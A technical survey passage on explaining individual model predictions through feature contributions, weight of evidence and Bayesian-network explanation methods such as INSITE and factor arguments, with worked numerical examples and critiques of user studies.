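# Feature contributions for explaining individual predictions, from Bayesian networks to neural networks

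## What it means for a feature to contribute to a prediction

A feature contribution is a signed number attached to one input of a trained model, for one particular prediction. It is positive if the input raised the model's output and negative if the input lowered it, and its magnitude is the size of the change. Researchers have developed ways to compute contributions for diagnostic systems, image classifiers, credit models and, more recently, language models. Much of the demand comes from settings where a single wrong prediction can have serious consequences and someone has to decide whether to trust it.

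A trained model can be treated as a function f that takes a list of feature values x = (x1, x2, …, xn), such as a patient's age, temperature and test results, and returns one number. That number may be a probability or a score whose sign gives the answer (positive for "yes", negative for "no"). Training adjusts f until it fits a set of past examples, and f stays fixed afterwards. A contribution method takes f and one x, and divides the output, or the difference between the output and some starting value, among the n features.

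### One prediction, and one model

Many explanations concern the model as a whole. Feature selection, for example, finds the inputs that help most across an entire training set. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) showed that this can miss the direction of a feature's effect. They trained a classifier to tell the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so petal size mattered in opposite directions for the two comparisons. Averaging over all the flowers can cancel these effects out, while explaining one flower at a time keeps the direction.

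A second, more persistent confusion is to treat a contribution as a fact about the world. A contribution describes the model f, which may represent the world poorly. *FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations from data, gives an example in which TreeSHAP, a standard tool for computing contributions in models built from decision trees, highlighted an "outcome leak" in a marketing dataset, meaning a variable that revealed the outcome to be predicted. This is a good explanation of the model's prediction, since a model will use a leak if it can, but it is useless for explaining what the marketing achieved.

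Researchers often read contributions, which describe a model, as evidence about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, the two most common contribution methods in that field, and found that about 42.5% did this. In the paper's simulations, where the true relationships were known, accurate prediction was necessary for contributions to match those relationships but far from sufficient, partly because many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. Correlation between features reduced the match most. Wang and colleagues advise using contributions to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

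None of this counts against using contributions to explain the model itself. Those explanations are judged by their faithfulness, which is how well they match what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. The two aims can require different calculations. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that when features are correlated, an analyst has to choose between being true to the model and being true to the data, and that the choice depends on the use. Their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery, favour different choices.

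### Where the answer is easy

Suppose the model is additive, so that its score is a constant plus one separate term for each feature:

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

Hardly anyone disputes that the contribution of feature i in an additive model is its own term, fi(xi). Poulin and colleagues used this definition in ExplainD, a 2006 system for explaining classifiers that add up evidence. They demonstrated it on naive Bayes (described below), logistic regression and linear support vector machines, which classify by the sign of a weighted sum.

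*Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, by Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, uses a small example to distinguish a feature's contribution from sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Let f = 2x1 + 2x2. The inputs (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both give an output of 4, and both partial derivatives equal 2 at each input, so the sensitivities are the same for the two predictions. The contributions, which are the terms 2x1 and 2x2, differ. They are (6, −2) for the first input and (−2, 6) for the second, so x1 raises the score and x2 lowers it in the first case, and the reverse is true in the second.

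Landecker and colleagues object that using the derivatives discards useful information, and they are right if the question is why the score is 4. Derivatives are useful for a different question, which is how the score would change if the input changed. Baehrens and colleagues, who define their explanations as derivatives of the predicted probability, had drug discovery in mind, where a chemist wants to know which change to a compound would improve it. A known weakness of their definition is that every derivative is zero where the probability is flat at 1 all around an input, even though something about that input must account for the high probability.

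The contributions (6, −2) measure both features from zero, but other baselines are possible. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, define a feature's contribution in a linear model as its weight times the difference between its value and a baseline value, so the contributions add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline. From a baseline of (1, 1), the input (3, −1) has contributions 4 and −4, which sum to zero because f(3, −1) and f(1, 1) are both 4. Zero is a natural baseline for a count of words in an email, but an arbitrary one for a temperature in Celsius.

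### Adding up evidence

Probabilities do not add in this way, since no amount of evidence can take them past 1. The usual remedy is to change the scale. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1/2 means odds of 1, and a probability of 9/10 means odds of 9. Bayes' theorem is simplest on this scale. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime manuscript typeset some seventy years later, calls this rule the factor principle.

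Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. Its basic property, according to Good's *Weight of Evidence*, is that "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" equals the final log-odds. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

A naive Bayes classifier applies this rule feature by feature. It assumes that the features are independent of one another, both among cases in the class and among cases outside it. The log odds of the class are then the prior log odds plus one weight of evidence per feature, so the classifier is an additive model. For example, if a disease affects one patient in five, the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −2 bits. Suppose a patient has one finding that is eight times as likely with the disease as without it, and another that is half as likely. The likelihood ratios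 of 8 and 1/2 contribute +3 and −1 bits. The total is −2 + 3 − 1 = 0 bits, or odds of 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

The same case shows why the log scale is useful. In the original order, the first finding raises the probability from 20% to about 67%, a gain of 47 percentage points, and the second lowers it to 50%. In the opposite order, the second finding lowers the probability to 11%, and the first then raises it by only 39 points. On the log scale, the first finding contributes 3 bits in either order. Good objects to differences in probability for a related reason. Moving from 1/2 to 3/4 and moving from 3/4 to 1 are both gains of 1/4, but only the move to 1 ends in certainty.

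Turing's example starts from the same prior odds of 1 to 4 that a man died of heart failure. His dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans (a bit is about 3 decibans), his father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his having a ground-floor bedroom adds 10. The prior odds subtract 6, leaving 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour. Turing admits that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used weight of evidence to explain machine-learned models, including those with many features and many classes.

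Sums like these can be worked out on a chart. In *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, Možina, Demšar and colleagues drew naive Bayes as a nomogram, which has one scale per feature. The reader looks up the points for each feature and adds them. Their example predicts survival on the *Titanic*. Of 2,201 people aboard, 711 survived, which gives odds of 0.48. In first class, 203 survived and 122 did not, which gives odds of 1.67, so first class contributes the natural logarithm of 1.67/0.48, or 1.25. The corresponding figure for women is 1.74, the largest on the chart, and Možina and colleagues set it at 100 points. Being a child gets slightly less than 50 points and raises the probability of survival from 32% to about 52%. Traveling in first class adds about 70 more points, which raises the probability to about 80%. The software suite Orange still includes the chart, as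 its *Nomogram* documentation shows.

An unknown value scores zero on this chart, so each contribution measures how much learning that feature's value changes the total. Men score about −30 points. The usual nomogram for logistic regression instead puts one value of each feature at zero, and redrawing a naive Bayes chart that way gives men 0 and women about 130. The predictions don't change, because the constant shifts to compensate.

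Možina and colleagues also found a case where naive Bayes goes wrong. Its chart nearly matched that of logistic regression except for the crew, who were all adults and nearly all men. Naive Bayes treats "crew", "adult" and "male" as separate pieces of evidence, so it counts some evidence more than once. The crew's score still accurately shows what the model computes.

Correcting for the overlap makes a finding's contribution depend on the order in which the findings are counted. Good's general rule is that two findings together carry the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given* the first. If the second merely repeats the first, it may contribute 3 bits when counted first and nothing when counted second.

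### When features act together

An interaction exists when the influence of one feature depends on the value of another. Butler and colleagues mention a model of bicycle rentals whose response to wind speed might change with the temperature. A simple example is the logical AND of two inputs, where f is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Changing x1 to 0 lowers the output to 0, so x1 seems to account for all of it. The same is true of x2, so the two contributions add up to 2 even though the output is 1.

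Giving each input a half restores the sum, and no other split seems fair, but the function itself does not determine this split. AND can be written as x1·x2, where neither feature has its own term, or as x1/2 + x2/2 − XOR/2, where XOR is 1 when exactly one input is on. In the second form, each feature has its own term, worth 1/2 at (1, 1). *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) uses equivalences of this kind to argue that the interaction should get only what the separate effects cannot explain. If all four input combinations are equally likely, AND at (1, 1) then splits into a constant of 1/4, 1/4 for each feature, and 1/4 for the interaction. This makes the split unique, but the interaction's 1/4 belongs to neither feature alone.

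The starting point matters more here than in a linear model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), two well-known methods give each feature 1/2. Starting from (1, 0), where only x2 changes, one of those methods gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid for different comparisons, and conclude that no contribution method is free of assumptions. A reader also can't tell from the contributions that the features interacted. The additive model (x1 + x2)/2 also has contributions of 1/2 and 1/2 at (1, 1) when starting from (0, 0), but setting x2 to 0 lowers its output only to 1/2, while the product falls to 0.

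Researchers have mostly taken one of two approaches to this problem. Removal means recomputing the output as if a feature's value were unknown and treating the change as that feature's contribution. An analyst can remove each feature alone, or remove every combination of features and average the effects, which yields the Shapley value from game theory. Removal needs only the model's outputs, but the analyst has to decide how to represent an unknown value in a model that requires a number for every input. Backward propagation of contributions uses the model's internal structure. It divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the inputs. It needs a rule for dividing the credit at every kind of unit, and a unit that behaves like AND poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

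### Four kinds of model

A **Bayesian network** represents variables as points joined by arrows that never form a closed loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. When a user enters findings, which are observed values such as a positive test, the network updates the probabilities of all the other variables. Naive Bayes is the simplest case, with one arrow from the class to each feature. In richer networks, findings can overlap, and then their weights of evidence no longer simply add.

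A **multilayer perceptron** is a neural network whose units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a curved function, often an S-shaped one that levels off at both ends. Because the function is curved, the effect of one input on the unit's output depends on how much the other inputs add to the sum.

Each hidden unit in a **radial basis function network** measures how close the input x is to a stored pattern P. A typical unit computes exp(−β‖x − P‖²), where ‖x − P‖ is the distance between them and β sets how quickly the response fades with distance. The network's output is a weighted sum of these responses. The squared distance is a sum over features, so the exponential becomes a product of one closeness factor per feature. The unit therefore acts as a soft AND, because a single feature far from its target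 brings the response close to zero, however well the others match.

A **hierarchical network**, as Landecker and colleagues use the term, alternates between layers that match patterns and layers that pool the results. They study image networks known as HMAX, in which radial basis function units compare small patches with stored patterns and the next layer keeps only the largest response from each group. A linear classifier takes the final layer as input, so the additive rule holds only for that last step.

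## INSITE: which findings moved a Bayesian network's conclusion

In a survey published in 1981, physicians' most prominent requirement for considering the use of a computer consultant was that it could explain its advice, as Suermondt and Cooper recall in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*. Suermondt had written INSITE, the subject of his 1992 thesis at Stanford, to explain the conclusions of any Bayesian network. When a probability surprised a user, INSITE could show which findings had produced it, which had counted against it, and the paths through the network by which each had affected it.

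An earlier program had dealt with the first two questions for a simpler kind of model. GLADYS, short for Glasgow Dyspepsia, was a decision aid for non-acute gastrointestinal symptoms (Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues, 1988, *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)*). Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones set out its method of explanation in 1984. *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) reproduces one of their tables, a balance sheet for peptic ulcer. It lists findings in favour of an ulcer on one side and findings against it on the other, each with its weight of evidence in centibans (about 30 to the bit).

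The balance sheet relies on a naive Bayes or tree-like structure. In a general network, findings can overlap, so a cough might be good evidence of a disease in one patient but worthless in another whose X-ray has already accounted for it. INSITE therefore removes findings and recomputes the conclusion instead of looking up weights.

### Why removal is exact here

A Bayesian network stores the joint probability of every combination of values of its variables, as a product of one factor per variable:

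P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn).

A Bayesian network doesn't need a finding for any particular variable to update the others, a process that Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, call evidence propagation. To remove a finding, the program runs the same computation without it. The result is the probability the network would have given if nobody had entered that finding.

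Behind the scenes, the network averages over the values that the unknown variable might have. If X is the removed variable, T the target (the variable whose probability needs explaining) and R the remaining findings, then

P(T | R) = Σ P(T | R, X = x) · P(X = x | R),

where the sum runs over the values x. Each value counts in proportion to its probability given the findings that remain, so this is conditional removal. A model that is only a formula f(x) has no P(X = x | R) to average with. In a Bayesian network the removal is as exact as the inference itself. INSITE works with any inference algorithm, as Lacave and Díez point out, including approximate ones.

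### Measuring how far the conclusion moved

A diagnosis can have more than two possible values, so INSITE needs one number for the size of a change in a whole distribution. Suermondt compared several measures, among them mean squared error and the absolute difference in log odds, and chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy. For two distributions P and Q over the values t of the target, it is

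KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log₂ (P(t)/Q(t)).

This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by P. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With logarithms in base 2, the unit is again the bit. For a yes-or-no target, a shift in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 is about 0.0003 bits and a shift from 0.90 to 0.91 is about 0.0008, so the same change in probability gives a larger value near certainty.

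Let S be the full set of findings. The cost of omitting a group of findings F is KL(P(T | S) ‖ P(T | S without F)), the divergence between the actual conclusion and the conclusion without F.

Chajewska and Draper objected in 1998 that the divergence is not symmetric, and so is not a true distance. Kyrimi and Marsh, in *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in ‘Hybrid’ Bayesian Networks*, reply that the asymmetry does no harm, because one of the two distributions, the conclusion from all the findings, stays fixed. A later version of their method, in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020), nevertheless uses the Hellinger distance instead, partly because the divergence is undefined where Q(t) is zero. This worry seems misplaced when findings are removed, because a value of the target that is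 impossible given fewer findings is still impossible given more. P(t) is then zero too, and by convention the term counts as zero.

### One finding at a time

INSITE's one-way analysis removes findings one at a time, keeping the values of all the others. Kyrimi and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented figures, in which six findings together raise the probability of a yes-or-no target from 0.097 to 0.2. The last column below gives Suermondt's measure for their figures.

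| Finding removed | Probability without it | Change due to the finding | Cost of omission (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | +0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.11 | +0.09 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 6 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.014 |
| All six | 0.097 | +0.103 | 0.069 |

The six separate changes add up to +0.01, although the findings together raised the probability by 0.103. The changes from removing findings one at a time don't necessarily sum to their combined effect.

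INSITE counts a finding as significant if its cost exceeds a threshold θ. Very few doctors could choose a sensible threshold in bits, so the user instead specifies how far the probability could shift without mattering to them, and INSITE calculates θ from that. If the user in the example would accept a shift halfway back to the prior, to 0.1485, θ is 0.0139 bits. Findings 3, 4 and 6 exceed this threshold, and finding 2 falls just below it. Kyrimi and colleagues wanted a program for emergency departments, where even specifying an acceptable shift takes too long, so their program lowers the threshold step by step until at least half of the findings exceed it.

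### Groups of findings

Removing findings one at a time fails when they duplicate each other. If two laboratory tests always agree, removing either one changes nothing, because the other carries the same information. Both tests then score zero, even if together they settled the diagnosis.

INSITE addresses this with a multi-way analysis, which tests every subset of the findings. A subset is *explanatory* if omitting it changes the conclusion by more than θ. It is *sufficient* if keeping only that subset changes the conclusion by at most θ. A finding is *crucial* if it belongs to every subset that is both explanatory and sufficient. If the two tests are the only findings, each test alone is sufficient but not explanatory. Only the pair is both, so INSITE correctly identifies both tests as crucial.

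The number of subsets doubles with each finding. Nine findings have 512 subsets and twenty have more than a million, and each subset requires another run of the network. INSITE therefore estimates the running time first and uses the one-way analysis if the full search would take too long. It then checks the one-way analysis by removing all the rejected findings at once. If that moves the conclusion by more than θ, the one-way list is unreliable. The one-way analysis would fail this check in the case of the duplicate tests, since removing both of them undoes the diagnosis.

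### Supporting and conflicting findings

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so INSITE determines the sign of a contribution separately. For each value of the target, it checks whether removing a finding raises or lowers the probability, and compares this with the effect of removing all the findings. In the table above, removing finding 1, 2 or 4 lowers the probability, as does removing all the findings, so these three support the conclusion. Findings 3, 5 and 6 conflict with it. When the target has three or more values, removing a finding can move the probability of one value in the same direction as removing all the findings, and that of another value in the opposite direction. Kyrimi and colleagues added categories for such cases.

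INSITE also checks whether a finding dominates the others, meaning that removing it alone changes the conclusion more than removing all the findings together. Kyrimi and colleagues' network, for example, predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in injured patients. For one patient it gave a probability of 11%, against roughly 9.6% for the average patient. The program marked three of the supporting findings as "very important", its label for dominant ones: at least 500 ml of fluids before arrival, a very low score for consciousness, and blood in the chest. The overall rise was small because there was also strong evidence against coagulopathy, namely a normal lactate level, the absence of a long-bone fracture and a systolic blood pressure of 168. Removing any one of the three dominant findings would have put the patient below the average risk.

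### Two causes of one effect

An alternative to removing each finding is to enter it alone and see how far it moves the prior. BANTER, a 1994 medical tutoring program based on INSITE's method, measured a finding's impact this way. Kyrimi and Marsh rightly warn that this test can mislead, because two findings together may act quite differently from either one separately. Removing findings one at a time has the same problem.

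Suppose a car fails to start (E) if its battery is flat (A) or its fuel tank is empty (B), and for no other reason. A and B are independent, and each has probability 0.1. We find that the car won't start and that its tank is empty, so the findings are E and B. The target is A.

The probability of E is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Since a flat battery always stops the car, P(A | E) = 0.1/0.19 = 0.526. Finding only that the tank is empty leaves the probability of A at 0.1, because the two causes are independent. With both findings, the probability of A is again 0.1, because an empty tank was bound to stop the car and the failure is therefore no longer evidence about the battery. This is called explaining away, where one cause accounts for an effect and removes the reason to suspect another.

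| Finding | Change in P(A) when entered alone | Change in P(A) due to the finding, by removal from the full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| E (car fails to start) | +0.426 | 0 |
| B (tank is empty) | 0 | −0.426 |

The two tests give opposite rankings. Entering each finding alone attributes all the influence to E and none to B, and removing each finding does the reverse. Each ranking correctly answers a different question. If a mechanic asks why the battery is not under suspicion when the car won't start, the answer is the empty tank. If the mechanic asks what could have cast suspicion on the battery, the answer is the failure to start.

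INSITE's safeguards do not restore E to the explanation. The cost of omission is 0.594 bits for B and zero for E, so the one-way analysis selects B alone. The check on the rejected findings then passes, since removing E changes nothing. In the search through all subsets, B alone is the only subset that is both explanatory and sufficient. This makes B crucial, although B alone does not move the battery's probability. The test for conflict is more informative because it flags B as conflicting with the rest of the evidence, which hints that something else had been pushing the probability up.

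If the mechanic counts E first, its weight of evidence is +3.32 bits, and B's is then −3.32 bits. If the mechanic counts B first, both weights are zero. The total is zero in either order. The Shapley value averages the changes in probability over the two orders, which gives +0.213 to E and −0.213 to B.

Measures that depend on the overall change in the target work less well here, because the target did not change overall. *An Explanation Mechanism for Bayesian Inferencing Systems* (Norton, 2013), a 1980s paper reissued online, multiplies the association between two events by the change in each one's probability. If both findings arrive in a single update, E and B each score zero. Chajewska and Draper proposed scoring an explanation by the fraction of the total change that it reproduces, which is undefined in this example because the total change is zero.

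### Chains of reasoning

INSITE also looks for the chains of variables that connect the findings to the target, because a list of findings doesn't show how they influence it. It runs the tests that need the least computation first, which leaves less work for the more demanding ones.

INSITE first uses only the network's arrows. It removes variables that cannot affect the target's probability, either because the findings block every path from them to the target or because they are unobserved effects with no findings further down. It then sets aside what Suermondt calls nuisance nodes, which influence the calculation but lie on no path from a finding to the target. A typical nuisance node is an unobserved cause of a variable on such a path. If all the paths from a finding pass through one variable that separates it from the target, called a "knot", INSITE splits the paths there to avoid analysing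 the same stretch twice.

INSITE next compares the probability of each variable on a path before and after the findings came in. If one of these probabilities has barely changed, the evidence probably isn't passing along the path, and INSITE discards the path. Suermondt exempts variables like E in the car example from this test and calls them proctored nodes. B reaches A only through E, their common effect, and an observed effect (or one with observed consequences of its own) can pass information between its causes however little its own probability changes.

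Finally, INSITE deletes arrows one by one and recomputes the target. This is cruder than removing a finding because it changes the model. Deleting an arrow may alter the target's probability even without any findings, which makes the effect on the evidence hard to interpret. If the prior hardly changes but the conclusion changes a lot, the arrow was needed to carry the evidence. INSITE then compares directions as it did for findings, highlighting the paths that agree with the conclusion and shading those that conflict with it.

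In the worst case, the work of searching grows exponentially with the number of variables and arrows. Kyrimi and colleagues avoid the search by considering only the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the coagulopathy network, this gave eleven candidates. After they dropped those already observed and those not on a path from the findings to the target, two were left: the severity of the tissue injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues.

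### Do the explanations help?

Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE on ALARM, a network of 37 variables that uses readings from operating-theatre monitors to calculate the probabilities of several emergencies. Six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students each judged ten written cases, with a short history and nine monitor readings per case. They first wrote down their diagnoses and next action unaided, then answered again after consulting the computer, which showed ALARM's probabilities either alone or with INSITE's explanations.

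Suermondt and Cooper paired participants by experience and cases by difficulty, and split each pair at random. Every participant saw half the cases with explanations and half without, in random order. This gave 65 "subject-cases" (one person judging one case) in each condition.

| Outcome, in subject-cases out of 65 | ALARM alone | ALARM with INSITE | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a new incorrect diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
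| Share of incorrect diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Confidence rose, as judged by an anaesthetist | 19 | 31 | < 0.05 |
| Confidence fell, as judged by an anaesthetist | 10 | 4 | (same test) |
| Rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |

The main benefit was that participants who received explanations rarely adopted new wrong ideas after consulting the computer. The evidence for this is weaker than the p-values suggest. The value of 0.03 for 7 against 1 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.06. The tests also treat ten judgments by the same person as if they came from ten different people. The result for confidence depended on how the researchers measured it. It showed a difference when the anaesthetist interpreted the planned actions, but not when participants chose among four types of action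 themselves (confidence rose in 24 subject-cases with explanations and 20 without).

Participants who saw explanations of ALARM's reasoning criticized the network as too simple more often than those who did not, although both groups used the same network. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that the explanations exposed how many possibilities the model left out. They call the difference significant, though its p-value of 0.10 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants did not find the advice any more helpful with explanations. According to Šutovský, they gave their highest rating to the feature that identified the diagnosis whose probability had changed most, and one of their lowest to the feature that showed the effect of evidence on intermediate variables.

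The study's main limitation is that Suermondt and Cooper used only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, to avoid misleading anyone. Doing better therefore meant agreeing more with the computer. Participants could have improved because they understood the reasoning or because a fluent explanation persuaded them, and telling these apart would require cases in which ALARM's conclusion was wrong. The first open question Suermondt and Cooper list is whether an explanation of bad advice would help users reject it or give them false confidence.

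Kyrimi and colleagues also used only cases that their network had classified correctly. They showed ten trauma cases to 16 clinicians and compared the program's explanations with the clinicians' own reasons. In 71% of 160 responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician had considered important. That is a weak test for a program that always selects at least half of the findings, because a random half would often pass it.

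## How evidence travels through a Bayesian network

INSITE keeps or discards a whole chain of variables and does not measure how much of a finding's evidence gets through each step. In *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, Almond, Madigan and Mosurski (1997) display weights of evidence on the network itself, as flows along the links between a finding and the target, so a user can see where evidence is lost.

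### Evidence as a flow

Take a chain of three yes-or-no variables, H → M → F. H is a disease, M is an inflammation that it often causes, and F is a positive blood test for the inflammation. Let P(M | H) = 0.9, P(M | not H) = 0.2, P(F | M) = 0.95 and P(F | not M) = 0.05. The test result carries log₂(0.95/0.05) = 4.25 bits about the inflammation. Its weight for the disease requires averaging over M:

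P(F | H) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

P(F | not H) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

This gives log₂(0.86/0.23) = 1.90 bits, less than half of the evidence that reached M. If one patient in ten has the disease, a positive test raises the probability of inflammation from 27% to 88%, but the probability of the disease only from 10% to 29%.

The loss occurs between M and H, because many people have the inflammation without the disease. Even a doctor who saw the inflammation directly would gain only log₂(0.9/0.2) = 2.17 bits of evidence for the disease. In the display Šutovský describes, the width of each channel represents the evidence that would pass if the intermediate variable were known, and a bar inside the channel represents the evidence that does pass. The bar is blue if the evidence favours the next variable and red if it counts against it. The links have no arrowheads because evidence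 often travels against the network's arrows, as it does here from F back to H.

The calculation proceeds link by link. If λ is the likelihood ratio that has arrived at M, the ratio at H is (0.9λ + 0.1)/(0.2λ + 0.8). In a longer chain, the same step applies at each link with that link's own probabilities. The ratio at H never exceeds 4.5, or 2.17 bits, however large λ becomes.

A list of findings doesn't show this bottleneck. Suppose a second test for the inflammation is also positive, with the same accuracy and independent errors. Together, the two tests carry 2.15 bits about the disease. Removing either one lowers the total by only 0.25 bits, so both look unimportant, much like the duplicate laboratory tests. The Shapley value gives each test 1.08 bits, which is fairer, but it doesn't show that a third test would be almost useless. The graph does show this, because the two tests already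 provide nearly all the evidence that the link from M to H can carry. A doctor who wants to know more about the disease needs a finding connected to it by another path.

Whichever test the user enters first gets 1.90 bits and the other gets 0.25, so the flows do not determine how to divide the credit between the two tests.

A path also depends on how the network is built. If we delete M and join H directly to F, with probabilities 0.86 and 0.23, the test has the same effect on the disease, and removing the test gives the same contribution, but the explanation no longer includes inflammation. A path therefore describes the model's internal structure, which its predictions alone don't determine.

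### More than one route

The flow from F to H is well defined because all of it must pass through M. Suppose instead that the disease causes two conditions, A and B, each with the probabilities that M had, and that an alarm F sounds if either is present. The alarm carries 2.25 bits about A if the disease has a prior probability of 10%, but 1.85 bits if the prior is 50%. A and B are connected through H as well as through F, so the weight at A already depends on the target's prior probability and cannot serve as a step towards the target.

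Almond and colleagues therefore required a single path between each finding and the target, and converted networks with loops into trees. The user merges variables into clusters, and an algorithm called SAHR then reduces the result until only one path remains for each finding. In the alarm example, merging A and B produces one variable with four values. The alarm rules out the value "neither", which has probability 0.01 with the disease and 0.64 without it, so the weight of evidence for the disease is log₂(0.99/0.36) = 1.46 bits, whatever the prior. But the picture no longer separates A's contribution from B's, and each yes-or-no variable added to a cluster doubles the cluster's number of values.

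Druzdzel and Henrion avoided the arithmetic by using only signs. Lacave and Díez explain that each link is positive or negative, and multiplying the signs along a path gives the direction of its influence. This works in networks with loops and needs no exact probabilities. However, when one path is positive and another is negative, the method often returns "unknown", and users most need an explanation in those cases.

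The coagulopathy network of Kyrimi and colleagues has opposing influences of this kind. It also has continuous variables, which a weight of evidence between two alternatives does not cover. The Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²), handles them with an integral in place of the sum. After listing the important findings, the program reports how the evidence changed the target's unobserved neighbours, and then which findings changed each neighbour. For the patient with an 11% risk, the probability of severe tissue injury had more than tripled, to 49%, while the probability of a normal oxygen supply to the tissues had risen to 95%. The clinicians liked the list of important findings but found the last level of detail too complicated. The explanations made no detectable difference to their trust in the predictions (p = 0.82) or to their planned actions. The program also reports only on the target's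 neighbours, so in a large network it leaves out most of the path from the findings to the target.

*Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2021) labels each link as a support or an attack. A value supports the next variable's current value if every replacement would make that current value less probable, and attacks it if every replacement would make it more probable. In the paper's example of a decision about playing outside, low air pressure supports the intermediate conclusion that it is raining, because high pressure would lower the probability of rain from 0.94 to 0.01. A SHAP explanation of the same decision leaves out the rain and links pressure directly to the decision. On one of six test datasets, 22.7% of SHAP's supports and attacks broke the rule that every replacement must move the probability in the expected direction. SHAP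 compares a value with an average, so some other value may support the conclusion even more strongly without this being an error in SHAP. A more serious limitation is that the paper treats only classifiers in which the variables pointing to any one variable influence it independently, which excludes cases where one finding matters only because of another.

### Arguments that join several paths

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) sets out to explain those cases. It redraws the network as a factor graph, with a node for each variable and each probability table, and links each table to the variables it contains. A factor argument is a directed route, or several routes that join, from one or more findings to the target through this graph, without cycles.

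The calculation works through the argument one table at a time. An update δ assigns a relative weight to each value of a variable. For a finding, the observed value has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. If φ is a table and δ₁, δ₂, … are the updates that enter it, the effect on the next variable X is

effect on X = (Σ φ · δ₁ · δ₂ · …) / (Σ φ),

where both sums run over all the table's variables except X. The division is meant to separate the news from what the table already implied. If several tables lead to X, their effects multiply. The strength of the whole argument is the logarithm of the final weight of the target value in question, divided by the average weight of the target's other values.

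For the chain from F to H, the formula gives weights of 0.95 to 0.05 at M and 0.86 to 0.23 at H, the same 4.25 and 1.90 bits as before. It is less accurate in the reverse direction. If a doctor knows that the patient has the disease and asks about inflammation, the formula multiplies the odds of inflammation by 7.4, which gives a probability of 73%. The network's own table gives 90%. The formula is off because it uses a prior of 50% for the disease; with the true prior of 10%, the factor would be 24.3. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that this step is purely heuristic.

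Their main contribution is a test for whether to present two arguments as one. Let A and B each have probability 1/2, and let C be true only if both are true, so the prior odds of C are 1 to 3. Observing A triples the odds, and so does observing B. If the two arguments were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 9, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. But C is certain once A and B are both known to be true. The program compares the combined argument's effect with the product of the separate effects. If they differ by more than a chosen threshold in log odds, it presents one joint argument. Otherwise it presents the arguments separately, in order of strength.

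The medical example uses Asia, a small demonstration network about lung disease. A patient has an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, and the target is lung cancer. The X-ray makes it likely that the patient has either tuberculosis or cancer. The absence of tuberculosis doesn't change the probability of cancer by itself, but together with the X-ray it makes cancer much more likely. The program combines the two findings into one argument and describes these steps in order. A list of contributions could give "no tuberculosis" a positive number, but could not show that the number depends on the X-ray.

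The method does less well with the car that failed to start. By the formula, the failure alone favours a flat battery by 2 to 1 (the true ratio is 10 to 1, since an empty tank was improbable beforehand), and the empty tank alone favours neither answer. The two together also favour neither, so the program correctly merges them at any threshold below one bit. Sevilla and colleagues have suitable wording for such cases, which first states what the effect would usually suggest and then how the other cause changes that. But the merged argument has a strength of zero, so a program that ranks arguments by strength and shows only the strongest would leave it out, even though it is the whole reason for not suspecting the battery.

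### How well factor arguments work

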